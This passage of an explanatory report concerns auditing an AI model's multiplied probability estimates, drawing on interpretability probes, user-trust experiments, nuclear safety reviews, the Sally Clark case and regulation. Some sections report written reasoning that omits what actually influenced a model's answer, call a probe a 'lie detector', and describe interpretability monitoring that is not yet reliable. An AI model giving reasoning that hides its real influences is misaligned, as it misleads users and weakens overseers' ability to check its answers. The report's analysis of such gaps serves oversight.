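A more common method uses probes, small statistical models that researchers train to predict something from a language model's internal numbers. Zhu and colleagues trained a simple probe on the true probabilities of their dice events. Its predictions were nearly perfect on the training questions, but on new questions they correlated slightly negatively with the true probabilities. An embedding contains thousands of numbers, so a probe can easily find patterns that hold only in its training data.

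Probes can work better with other designs and more data. Sarfati and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether a forecasting model's answer would be correct. On new questions, the probe for the 8-billion-parameter model had a calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. Answers with a stated confidence of 93% were right only 70% of the time.

But the probe ranked correct answers above wrong ones no better than the stated confidence did. This suggests that the stated confidence contained about as much information as the probe and was mostly on the wrong scale, which ordinary recalibration can fix. A test on mathematics problems, using a model trained to state accurate confidence, supports this. The recalibrated stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.125, slightly lower than the probe's 0.143, although the probe was better at ranking.

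The case for probes is stronger where a model's stated confidence omits information. In GLM-4.5-Air, a probe was better than stated confidence at both ranking and calibration. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that probes did better in all three subject areas it tested.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) offers one explanation, based on a version of Qwen2.5 7B without assistant training. Probes could predict both the model's accuracy and its stated confidence from its internal activations, but the two corresponded to directions at right angles. The internal signal behind the stated confidence can therefore be consistent and still be a poor indicator of whether the answer is right.

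A model's stated confidence can, however, reflect an internal assessment of its answer. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found that Gemma 3 27B forms such an assessment right after answering, before it is asked for one. When they copied the internal numbers at that point from a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, even though the question and answer had not changed. The assessment also contained information that the answer's token probabilities did not.

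Probes can also help check whether a model's written reasoning is faithful. In the 107 cases where removing a news article changed the stated probability but not the written reasoning, the probe's output moved in the same direction as the stated probability 78.5% of the time. This shows that the probe can detect an influence missing from the written reasoning. It doesn't show that the model was lying, although Sarfati and colleagues call the probe a "lie detector".

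Most of these probes also estimate confidence in an answer. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) trains probes in 12 models on sentences of the form "Given x, P". Because these sentences are conditional, the probes are closer to the factors of a compounded estimate. The paper then measures how often a belief survives when it is combined with other claims that the model doesn't reject.

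Some beliefs survived less often than others of equal strength. In 83% of the combinations of model and subject, these less stable beliefs moved more on average when a user repeatedly challenged them. The assistant could likewise give up one factor of 0.25 more easily than another. But the study used statements about facts such as the locations of cities, and a belief can be false even if it survives every challenge.

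Training a probe also adds information that the model may not have had. Gao and colleagues trained a classifier on embeddings of patient records, and for sepsis it did almost as well as one trained on the records themselves. The classifier had learned from the patients' diagnoses which numbers in the embeddings mattered, so its success doesn't show that the language model had estimated the risk. A flood probe would need many resolved cases, which an analyst could also use to build an external model that the homeowner could inspect.

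### Access to commercial models

The homeowner can't use these internal methods on most commercial assistants. Kumaran and colleagues note that most deployed models don't even provide token probabilities, and the probes need far more access than that.

Developers can examine their own models, but their tools have limits as well. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to understand its models completely to work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that reading a model's output may become less informative, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

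The team already monitors models with tools that translate internal activity into text, but it doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard. It built them to catch unwanted behavior, not to check probabilities. Even if such a tool found a stable probability of 0.25 for the pump inside the model, someone would still have to compare it with the records of real pumps.

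## Studies of how users respond to probabilities and explanations

The homeowner can't look inside the assistant, so an audit has to start from the number on the screen and the steps that usually come with it. The steps might help people notice a wrong answer or just make it more convincing. Several research groups have tested this by showing people the same kinds of AI answers with different explanations.

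### Catching wrong answers

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high school graduates eight hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from an engineering entrance exam. The participants knew the subjects but could rarely solve the problems. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, had answered four of the eight incorrectly. Participants judged whether each of the model's answers was right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

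Five groups of 25 people were shown the answer. One group saw only the answer. The other four also saw, respectively, R1's full reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument for the answer that another model had written afterwards, and arguments both for and against the answer.

| Shown with the answer | Answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Accuracy |
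|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning | 64.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 58.5% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| Argument for | 66.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 57.3% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

False trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and accuracy is the share of all judgments that were right. Guessing would give about 50% for both. The paper's appendix lists accuracies that differ from the ones reported here by up to 1.3 percentage points, which is too little to change the comparison.

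According to the abstract, reasoning and one-sided arguments are persuasive but not informative, and only the two-sided explanation helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. The table supports this only in part. People who read the full reasoning accepted many more right answers than people who saw no explanation, without accepting more wrong ones, and they were exactly as accurate as people who read both sides. Every type of explanation reduced false trust.

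The criticism fits the one-sided argument better, because people who read it accepted more wrong answers than any other group. Their odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.7 times those of people who read both sides, and the difference was statistically significant. People who read the full reasoning did not differ significantly on this measure from those who read both sides, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers.

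The two-sided explanation still has an advantage when accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. Its readers accepted the fewest wrong answers, though they also accepted fewer right ones than readers of the full reasoning. For the homeowner, believing a figure that is too low is probably the worse mistake, so it makes sense to ask the assistant for the best reasons why 1.8% might be an underestimate. Commercial assistants usually show a summary of their reasoning, and summaries helped accuracy less than either the full reasoning or the two-sided explanation.

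Participants judged answers less accurately when they said the full reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. In those cases, they had accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they said the reasoning hadn't helped, they had accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. They gave these ratings after judging each answer, so some may have called the reasoning unhelpful because they had already rejected its conclusion.

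### When explanations help most

Explanations made a much larger difference in one of the experiments in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). Eighty university students, in four groups of 20, each answered ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. All saw ChatGPT-5's answers, six of which were right. Some also saw its probability for each answer option, its explanation, or a human expert's explanation.

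| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed when it was right | Corrected it when it was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

A student who copied ChatGPT-5's answer every time would have scored 60%. Only the students who saw its explanation scored higher, and they still left more than half of its wrong answers uncorrected. The probabilities were of little use to students because ChatGPT-5 often assigned a very high probability to a wrong answer. Better-calibrated probabilities might have helped more.

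The ranking was different when another 100 students solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel in a pattern of shapes. Students without AI got 24.6% right, and the four groups with AI got between 53.5% and 60.5%. The group that saw probabilities did best, and it corrected 37.5% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 16.2% for the group that saw a model's explanation. But the differences among the four AI groups were not statistically significant. The probabilities and explanations also came from different AIs, with a specialized puzzle-solving program producing the probabilities and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the explanations.

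The puzzle probabilities contained information that students failed to use. Cohen and colleagues applied a simple rule to that group's results afterwards, accepting the AI's answer when its top probability was much higher than the second-highest and otherwise keeping the student's. The rule would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%. No separate group tested the rule, so the gain may be smaller in practice.

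Cohen and colleagues suggest that a verbal explanation suits a verbal problem better than a visual explanation does. Another, simpler reason may be that an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a student can compare each step of the explanation with the text. The homeowner can check the logic of the flood estimate in the same way, for example by asking whether the pump has to fail for the damage to occur. But nothing in the homeowner's question confirms that the pump's chance of failure is 0.25.

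Readers also have trouble noticing what an explanation leaves out. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested people on chains of reasoning, some with planted errors. Trust correlated with agreement with the model's verdict (0.82), and people who reported more trust tended to detect fewer errors (−0.45). Participants seldom noticed omitted steps, perhaps because readers fill in a missing premise without realizing it. The burst pipe missing from the flood estimate could be even harder to notice, because readers can often infer a missing premise from the steps around it, but nothing in a chain about storms and rivers suggests a burst pipe.

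### Confidence without much more accuracy

The homeowner might also use the steps to predict what the assistant would say in a different case, such as a house with a new pump. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested this kind of prediction. They showed 28 people a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then asked them to predict GPT-4's answer to a related question. For example, the first question might be whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the second whether it could outrun a sports car. In a second phase, participants also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

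Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while accuracy rose from 0.614 to 0.634. The accuracy gain is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Some of the extra confidence may have come from practice, since the explanations always came second.

Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question, but they could also mislead. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as a case where a persuasive detail did not determine the model's next answer. Similarly, a homeowner who reads that the pump factor is 0.25 "because the pump is old" might expect a new pump to lower the estimate a lot, but the assistant might still answer 0.20.

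Hong and Roth also had language models make the predictions in place of people. Explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger model's by about 15, compared with two points for people. On the questions that people had answered, a model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. Developers who use a language model to test whether explanations help users could therefore greatly overestimate the benefit.

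Cohen and colleagues found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy among 27 students who solved visual puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 after the explanation. The sample was small, so the study could have missed a modest benefit from the explanations.

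In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had people read answers by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, and estimate how likely each answer was to be right. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. With GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A chain of four factors may therefore seem more reliable than "about 2%" just because it is longer.

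The models' token probabilities contained information that their explanations did not convey. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the models assigned the right answer the higher probability about 75% to 78% of the time. Readers of the ordinary explanations were more confident in the right answer only 59% to 60% of the time.

Readers also overestimated how often the models were right on multiple-choice questions. Part of this overestimate could come from the study's design, because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models' confidence was low. A reader who expected the models' usual accuracy would have overestimated their accuracy on this set. The choice of questions can't explain why readers had such trouble telling right answers from wrong ones.

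Plain statements of uncertainty helped readers judge the model's answers. Readers were least confident after "I am not sure", more confident after "I am somewhat sure", and most confident after "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings for which the wording happened to match the model's own confidence, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. However, readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate.

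### What people think a percentage means

Most participants in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a study of confidence indicators in chatbots, preferred percentages to labels such as "high" and "low" because percentages seemed more exact. But they disagreed about what the percentages meant. Some took them as the chance that the answer was correct, others as the share of the answer that was accurate, and others as the share that came from the cited source. Several switched between these meanings during their interviews.

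A display can make this confusion worse. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested 208 people on a fact-checking system that gave a verdict and a certainty. It judged one claim, that a windmill can never generate as much energy as went into building it, to be false with 31% certainty. The researchers had calculated the certainty from how the model's token probabilities were spread between "true" and "false". This is different from the chance that the claim was false, because if that chance had been 31%, the system should have called the claim true.

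Participants still paid attention to the system's certainty, using its verdict 62.6% of the time when the certainty was above 50% and 46.5% of the time when it was below. They reported using the certainty in 31.0% of their decisions, compared with 67.8% for the two source documents that came with each claim. Their use of the verdict did not differ significantly whether the system explained its verdict, explained its uncertainty or gave no explanation.

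Participants used 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones, a wider gap than in any group that Palod and colleagues tested. Having the evidence at hand may be the reason, but the tasks differed in many other ways. Every participant had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents helped.

Placing evidence next to the answer seems to get people to read it. In this study, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, whereas only 10% to 28% of people in earlier studies clicked on links to sources. Written explanations partly replaced this reading, since 83% of people without one opened everything, compared with 55% to 57% of people with one. Users would therefore be more likely to check the 0.30 if an assistant quoted the river-gauge record beside it than if it only linked to the record, and a fluent paragraph about the river might make them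 less likely to check.

People also gave more credit to evidence that contained statistics, even though Warren and colleagues had removed the names of the sources. A factor such as 0.30 could benefit in the same way, whether it was based on forty years of readings or on no data at all.

### Decimal places and ranges

In the experiment closest to this case, "1.8%" was slightly less believable than "about 2%". Witteman, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable*, had 3,422 people fill in a mock calculator for the lifetime risk of kidney cancer. The result was always close to 2%, but the number of decimal places varied at random.

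| Decimal places | Example | Found it highly believable | Recalled it exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 52% | 93% |
| 1 | 1.9% | 45% | 83% |
| 2 | 1.87% | 45% | 70% |
| 3 | 1.867% | 42% | 43% |

The differences in believability were small. When people compared two versions of a figure directly, 80% found them equally believable. Slightly more of the rest found the version with fewer decimals more believable, but more people chose the version with extra decimals as accurate and scientific.

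Precision can be more persuasive when it comes from a person. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* describes experiments in which people judged advisers more confident when their answers were more precise. In a price-guessing game, participants preferred advisers who said $63 to those who said $60.

Zhang and Schwarz (2013), in *The power of precise numbers*, compared human and computer sources directly. They told 112 people the price of a DVD drive and asked what the retailer had paid for it. When the price came from the retailer, people guessed a cost $8.20 below a price of $30 but only $4.70 below a price of $29.75, so their guesses stayed closer to the precise price. When a computer program had supposedly calculated the price, the guesses were $7.60 and $8.10 below, respectively, and precision had no significant effect. Zhang and Schwarz explain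 that listeners expect a person, but not a program, to have a reason for being precise.

A chat assistant falls between these cases because it is a program that converses like a person, and both experiments predate such assistants. They therefore don't show whether "1.8%" from an assistant is more persuasive than "2%". The better reason to round is that the factors rarely justify the decimal, and Witteman and colleagues found that rounding makes the figure easier to remember without making it less believable.

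Giving a range also does little harm to a speaker's credibility. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* describes a principle that the precision of an estimate should match the uncertainty of the outcome. Under this principle, speakers become less credible when they give an exact prediction of something nobody can calculate. In research cited by *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, people found single forecasts and ranges about equally credible before they knew the outcome, and ranges more credible afterward. If the basement does flood, a homeowner who was told "about 2%, but possibly as high as 6%" has less reason to feel misled than one who was told "1.8%".

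### Chains of multiplied probabilities

We found no experiments that show users a chain of multiplied probabilities. The closest is *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment that displayed an AI's uncertainty for each token, for each relation stated in the answer, or for the answer as a whole. The display for each relation is the most similar to a list of the factors in such a chain, since each number belongs to a specific claim.

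People who saw uncertainty at that level clicked on fewer links and searched the web less. They reported relying more on the AI, including its uncertainty information, but they did not agree with it more often and were less confident in their own final answers. If factors have the same effect, the homeowner might study the 0.25 and the 0.60 closely and never look up how often pumps fail. The token-level display increased agreement with the AI without helping people detect errors.

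The other experiments apply only partly here. Their participants mostly decided whether an answer was right or wrong, whereas the homeowner has to decide whether 1.8% is too low and by how much. A compounded estimate also contains a multiplication that anyone can verify. Nobody has tested whether checking it makes people more careful about the factors or reassures them about numbers they haven't checked.

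A suitable experiment would use risks known from good records, such as equipment failures. Some participants would see only the final figure, some the chain, and some the chain with the relevant records. Some chains would be correct, and the others would contain a planted error, such as a pump factor of 0.25 where the records show 0.50. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) uses a similar design for ordinary reasoning, in which participants pick the step with the error or say there is none. The correct chains are essential because a participant who distrusts every factor would also catch every planted error.

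Participants would then estimate the risk themselves. If the planted error had cut the figure from 3.6% to 1.8%, a chain that helped people check it would move their estimates back towards 3.6%, whereas one that only persuaded them would leave their estimates closer to 1.8% than those of people who had seen no steps.

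## Cases from nuclear safety, courts and regulated decisions

Nuclear engineers and courts argued over multiplied probabilities decades before chat assistants produced them. The detailed public records of those arguments show how checks on such numbers can succeed or fail, but not how often they succeed, because people mostly document cases in which a number mattered a great deal or was badly wrong.

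### Event trees, fault trees and the Reactor Safety Study

Engineers use event trees to work out how a reactor's safety systems might fail together. An event tree starts from a triggering event, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether that system works. Engineers multiply the conditional probabilities along each path. The assistant's flood estimate follows a single path through such a tree.

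A fault tree traces a system's failure back to its causes. Suppose the homeowner's pump has a backup battery. The pump then fails if its motor burns out, or if the power goes out and the battery also fails. Suppose that after a storm and a river flood, the probability is 0.06 that the motor burns out, 0.40 that the power goes out and 0.50 that the battery fails. The chance of losing both power and battery is then 0.20, and the chance that the pump fails is 1 − 0.94 × 0.80, or about 0.25. The tree also shows where to look for a common cause. If the water that shorts out the power also reaches the battery, the battery's chance of failure might be 0.80 instead of 0.50, and the pump's would then be about 0.36.

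The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) began the first systematic study of reactor accidents along these lines in 1972, under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The AEC's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published it in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, also known as WASH-1400.

*WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a history written for the NRC, describes an absurdly low earlier estimate of 10⁻¹⁶ for a major accident, which would let a reactor run for 700,000 times the age of the universe before having one. Multiplying the failure rates of just four safety systems that each fail once in 10,000 uses can produce a number that small, if one assumes that they fail independently. Such numbers are also hard to proofread. Bartel's history first printed the estimate as 10⁻⁶, which is ten billion times as large, and the NRC corrected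 it in an *Errata*.

WASH-1400's results were less extreme but still very reassuring. In its press release, the NRC put the chance that a reactor accident would kill a person living near a plant at one in five billion per year.

The study had already been through one round of comments. In a *Review of the Reactor Safety Study* (1974), the AEC's regulatory staff suggested explaining and justifying the methods better, and the NRC published an *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975) as an appendix to the final version. Congressman Morris Udall still had misgivings, especially about the Executive Summary, and in 1977 the NRC appointed a review group under Harold Lewis, a professor at the University of California.

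Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the study's trees but criticized its probability estimates. Hendrie (1979), the NRC's chairman, sent Congress a policy statement listing their findings. Lewis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they believed that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty because of inadequate data, common-cause failures that nobody had been able to quantify, and some questionable statistics. They also concluded that the Executive Summary described the report poorly, and that the study's staff had ignored or evaded some sound criticisms.

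Reviewers could find these faults because the study set out its accident sequences, data and assumptions, but its unclear writing made the reasoning hard to trace and crippled many attempts at review. The assistant's four factors are much easier to read, but they give a reviewer far less to examine. The 0.25 has no data source or range, and a reviewer can't tell from the answer whether the figure allows for a common cause.

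### What the regulator kept

In January 1979, the NRC accepted the review group's findings. It withdrew its endorsement of the Executive Summary and said it did not regard the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. But it supported using the study's method more widely.

The NRC's instructions to its staff are a useful guide to using a chain of estimates whose total is doubtful. Staff could use the technique to compare designs or rank accident sequences. They could use it to estimate a subsystem's absolute chance of failure only if they had adequate data and could either quantify the uncertainty or support a deliberately cautious analysis. When they compared nuclear risk with other risks, they had to mention how hard it is to be confident in estimates of probabilities far below those tested by experience. For example, 300 reactor-years without an accident rule out, with 95% confidence,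 only accident rates above about 1% per reactor per year.

Comparisons are safer because errors that affect both options cancel out. If a battery cuts the pump's chance of failure from 0.25 to 0.05, the risk from that route falls by 80%, whether the chance of a severe storm is 0.40 or 0.60. But the homeowner needs the absolute risk to decide whether the battery is worth its price.

The NRC's staff also looked for past decisions that had relied on WASH-1400. Their survey, circulated by agency lawyer Stephen Lewis (1979), found many mentions of the study but only three uses that needed reconsideration. It also found that some letters and analyses didn't make clear how much they relied on the study. A company that uses assistants' estimates would face the same problem if it kept no record of which decisions depended on them.

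Ten weeks after the policy statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. According to a history from the American Nuclear Society, WASH-1400 had identified key weaknesses that led to the accident, which restored the report's credibility. The NRC wrote in the Federal Register (1995) that both major investigations of the accident had recommended wider use of probabilistic methods to supplement the traditional ones.

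The accident supported the study's account of how reactors fail more than its probabilities, since one accident can't confirm a small probability. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objected that later assessments assumed far fewer mistakes by plant workers than operating experience showed. Critics could check this assumption because the assessments included it and there was a record of real mistakes.

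### The Sally Clark case

In November 1999, an English jury convicted the solicitor Sally Clark of murdering her two baby sons, who had died at 11 and 8 weeks old. The Court of Appeal later quashed the convictions. Its judgment, *Clark, R v* (2003), explains why and describes how a probability calculated by multiplication entered the trial.

The prosecution asked Roy Meadow, a professor and expert witness, about a forthcoming report on cot deaths, which are sudden infant deaths that doctors can't explain. The report considered three risk factors: the mother's age, smoking in the household and whether anyone in it earned a wage. For a family with none of these risk factors, it put the chance of a cot death at 1 in 8,543. Meadow told the jury that the chance of two cot deaths was this figure multiplied by itself, or about 1 in 73 million. He added that, with 700,000 births a year, this would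 happen about once a century. He compared it to backing an 80-to-1 winner in the Grand National, a horse race, four years in a row.

Squaring the figure treats the two deaths as independent, but genes or conditions in the home could make a second death much more likely after a first. If a first death made a second ten times as likely, the result would be 1 in 7.3 million.

Professor Berry, a defence witness and one of the report's four editors, pointed out the mistake during the trial, objecting that squaring the figure was an illegitimate oversimplification. The report included a warning that its figures didn't account for other factors that might run in families, but the jury saw only a table without the text. The judge also told the jury that courts do not convict people on statistics. The jury convicted Clark by 10 votes to 2.

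Criticism of the figure continued after the verdict, and O'Sullivan reported in *The numbers game* that leading authorities were challenging it. At Clark's first appeal, in 2000, the court accepted that 1 in 73 million did not help decide whether the deaths were natural. It still dismissed the appeal, because it considered the rest of the evidence overwhelming and thought the exact figure didn't affect the broad point that repeated cot deaths are rare.

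The Royal Statistical Society replied in 2002 that the error was probably very large and almost certainly worked against Clark. It also explained the prosecutor's fallacy, the mistake of treating the chance of two cot deaths as the chance that Clark was innocent. Two murders by a parent are also rare, and the jury had to compare the two explanations. If the chance of such a double murder were, for illustration, 1 in 500 million, two cot deaths would be nearly seven times as likely, even at 1 in 73 million.

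The homeowner could make the same mistake after a flood by taking the 1.8% to mean that a failed pump was an unlikely cause. Pump failure would account for about half of all floods, because the other routes considered earlier have probabilities of 0.9% (a flood despite a working pump) and 1% (a burst pipe).

The court quashed Clark's convictions in 2003 mainly because of medical evidence. The pathologist had not disclosed test results that showed bacteria in the younger boy's spinal fluid, and a new expert concluded that an infection had probably killed the boy. The judges heard only brief argument about the statistics, but thought that full argument would probably have given them a separate reason to allow the appeal.

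They also described a way to question the figure without mathematics. Clark had taken part in a public programme that gave advice and monitoring to families who had lost a baby to cot death. If a second cot death were as unlikely as Meadow's figure implied, that programme would have been wasted effort. A homeowner can look for similar conflicts, such as an assistant's very low flood risk estimate for a street where insurers charge a lot for flood cover.

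### Language models as stand-ins for experts

Risk assessment for AI still relies mostly on tests of what a model can do, not on estimates of the harm it may cause. Researchers at SaferAI, an organization that works on AI risk management, are trying to change this by following the nuclear example. They have built nine models of cyberattacks in which the attackers use AI. Each one estimates the expected damage per year as follows:

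damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack

The chance of success is itself a product of conditional probabilities, one for each step the attack requires, such as getting into a network, gaining administrator rights and spreading to other machines.

For one scenario, an attack on a small company, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how the factors would change if the attackers had an AI that could solve test problems up to a certain difficulty. Each expert gave a best guess, a lower and an upper bound, and a confidence that the true value lay between them. Superforecasters then led a discussion of the disagreements, and the experts estimated again. A program draws many random values from the resulting ranges to calculate a range for the total.

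This process took eight weeks and cost $10,000, so the researchers also tested language models as substitutes. On the same scenario, the models' probabilities were reasonably close to the experts', but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage were more conservative. If a model halves both of these quantities, its estimate of yearly damage is a quarter of the experts', even if all its probabilities match theirs.

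Agreement with experts on one scenario is weak evidence of accuracy, because nobody has scored the experts' estimates against outcomes. SaferAI has not yet compared its models with real incidents and advises against using the estimates directly for decisions. The calculation also treats the factors as independent when it combines their uncertainties, although one mistaken belief about attackers' skill could affect the estimates for several steps.

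The models may be more useful for comparisons, as in the NRC's instructions. In the estimates, gaining administrator rights was a bigger obstacle for attackers without AI than spreading through the network. For attackers with the AI systems of late 2025, spreading through the network was the bigger obstacle. A company could use this to decide which defense to strengthen, even if it doubted the total.

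One critic expects that asking the experts directly about the total damage would be more accurate, but agrees that writing out the steps makes their estimates easier to audit. The critic adds that modeling contributes more in the nuclear case. An engineer can often find failure records for a valve or a pump, whereas many of the probabilities in a cyberattack model are themselves judgments.

### Explaining an automated credit score

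European law sometimes gives people a right to an explanation. In the EU Court of Justice case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because she had failed an automated credit assessment. The credit agency told her that it had weighted certain data about her equally. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the agency's information even suggested that her credit was very good.

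The EU court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. For a credit profile, telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. If the agency believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much she may see.

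This right would not cover a homeowner who only asks an assistant for a flood estimate. It could apply if an insurer let an assistant automatically refuse flood cover based on the homeowner's personal data. A list of four factors would probably be concise and intelligible enough, but the insurer would also have to know that the assistant had applied them. The experiments on written reasoning show that the list alone can't establish this.

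The insurer could get better evidence by changing one item in the application, such as the age of the house, and running the assistant many times on both versions. It could then tell the homeowner how often the decision changed. But the homeowner would still not know whether 1.8% was accurate.

### Letting clinicians review a recommendation

US guidance on clinical software asks for more information about accuracy. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued by the Food and Drug Administration, explains when software that advises health professionals falls outside the legal definition of a medical device. One of the four conditions is that the software is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, instead of relying primarily on the software. The guidance isn't binding, but it recommends that developers provide:

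- the intended use, users and patients
- the medical information the software needs, and how good that information has to be
- a plain-language account of how they developed and tested the algorithm, including the data and the results of clinical studies
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including anything missing or unexpected in the data

Suppose a doctor asks a general chat assistant how likely a treatment is to fail, and it lists four factors that multiply to 1.8%. The list gives some of the reasoning about the patient, and the assistant could add which test results it lacked. But the list doesn't describe any data from similar patients or any study of how accurate such estimates are. A longer explanation can't fill this gap, because someone has to do the study. If the assistant cited a clinical study for each factor, the doctor could check the factors but would still have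 no evidence that the 1.8% estimate was accurate.

The FDA also doesn't consider software for urgent decisions to meet the condition, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its output. The agency doesn't intend to enforce device rules for certain software that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk from ordinary clinical information, but it continues to oversee software that makes the same estimate for the next 24 hours.

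The exemption covers only software for health professionals. Software that gives such recommendations to patients or their caregivers counts as a device no matter how well it explains them, although the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules for some of this software. A patient can read the same four factors as a doctor but usually has less medical knowledge, and so is less likely to notice if one of them is wrong.

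## A worked audit of one estimate

For the basement, the assistant gave factors of 0.40 for a severe storm, 0.30 for the river, 0.25 for the pump and 0.60 for the damage, and answered 1.8%. The homeowner can check this answer in seven steps. Their order helps because the direct question in step 4 is easier to interpret once the homeowner has looked for missing routes. The new figures about the house, the river and the assistant's replies are invented.

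### 1. Recompute the product

Running `0.40 * 0.30 * 0.25 * 0.60` returns 0.018. This check takes a minute and rules out only an arithmetic mistake.

A current assistant is unlikely to get such a short product wrong. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) found in *AI-rithmetic* that frontier models added two whole numbers less accurately as the numbers got longer, mostly because they misaligned digits or failed to carry. But *Close enough?* (2026) notes that deployed models have improved and often use tools for larger calculations. If the assistant runs the code itself, the homeowner should check that the numbers in the code match those in the answer.

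### 2. Ask where each factor came from

The homeowner asks for the source of each factor and looks for records. Suppose weather data show a severe storm in 18 of the last 40 winters, and gauge records show the river overtopped its bank in 7 of those 18. The storm factor becomes 0.45 and the river factor 0.39, which raises the estimate from 1.8% to 2.6%. The assistant's reply gives its own judgment as the source of the other two factors, 0.25 and 0.60. The homeowner finds no records to replace them and marks them as guesses.

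A source counts only if the homeowner has opened it and found the number there. It also matters which records the assistant chose. In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, Cao, Du and colleagues (2026) built a forecasting system called AuditForecast that picks a statistical model, looks up its inputs and computes a starting probability with code. For one type of question about stock prices, 91.8% of its forecasts used the same kind of model, but the stock's volatility, a key input, came from different data. Two assistants could likewise cite "the river records" and use different gauges or decades.

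This step may take an afternoon, longer than any other step that needs only a chat window and public records. It is worth the time because it brings in information that doesn't come from the model. But it can't reveal ways a flood could happen that the chain leaves out.

### 3. Look for missing conditions and missing routes

A user can test whether a factor is conditional on the earlier steps by asking for it again in a new chat, with the conditions spelled out: a severe storm has hit, the river is over its bank, and the pump is ten years old. This is a better test than just asking whether the factor is conditional, because the assistant can answer yes even when it isn't. If the assistant in the new chat gives the pump a 0.40 chance of failing, because the power may be out, the original route has a probability of 4.2%.

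The homeowner also asks how else the loss could happen. The two routes considered earlier, a large loss with the pump running and a burst pipe, add about 1% each, bringing the total to about 6.2%.

AuditForecast needs similar checks because it adjusts its starting probability for recent developments. It checks that each adjustment reflects new information and that no two adjustments have the same underlying cause. Leaving out either check worsened the Brier score from 0.076 to about 0.082, though the test covered only 37 events.

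Cao and colleagues had a language model compare some of the system's reports with later events, and it judged that the reports had included only 74% of the important factors knowable at the time. Some of the missing factors had already turned up in the system's own searches. News of a ceasefire with Iran drove a stock market rally in April 2026, but only about half of the relevant forecasts counted it as a factor. The assistant's list of routes could have similar gaps, so it makes sense to ask a plumber or a neighbor too.

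### 4. Ask for the whole event in a fresh chat

The homeowner spends a few minutes describing the house in a new chat, with any memory feature switched off, and asks only for the chance of a basement flood costing more than $10,000 this winter.

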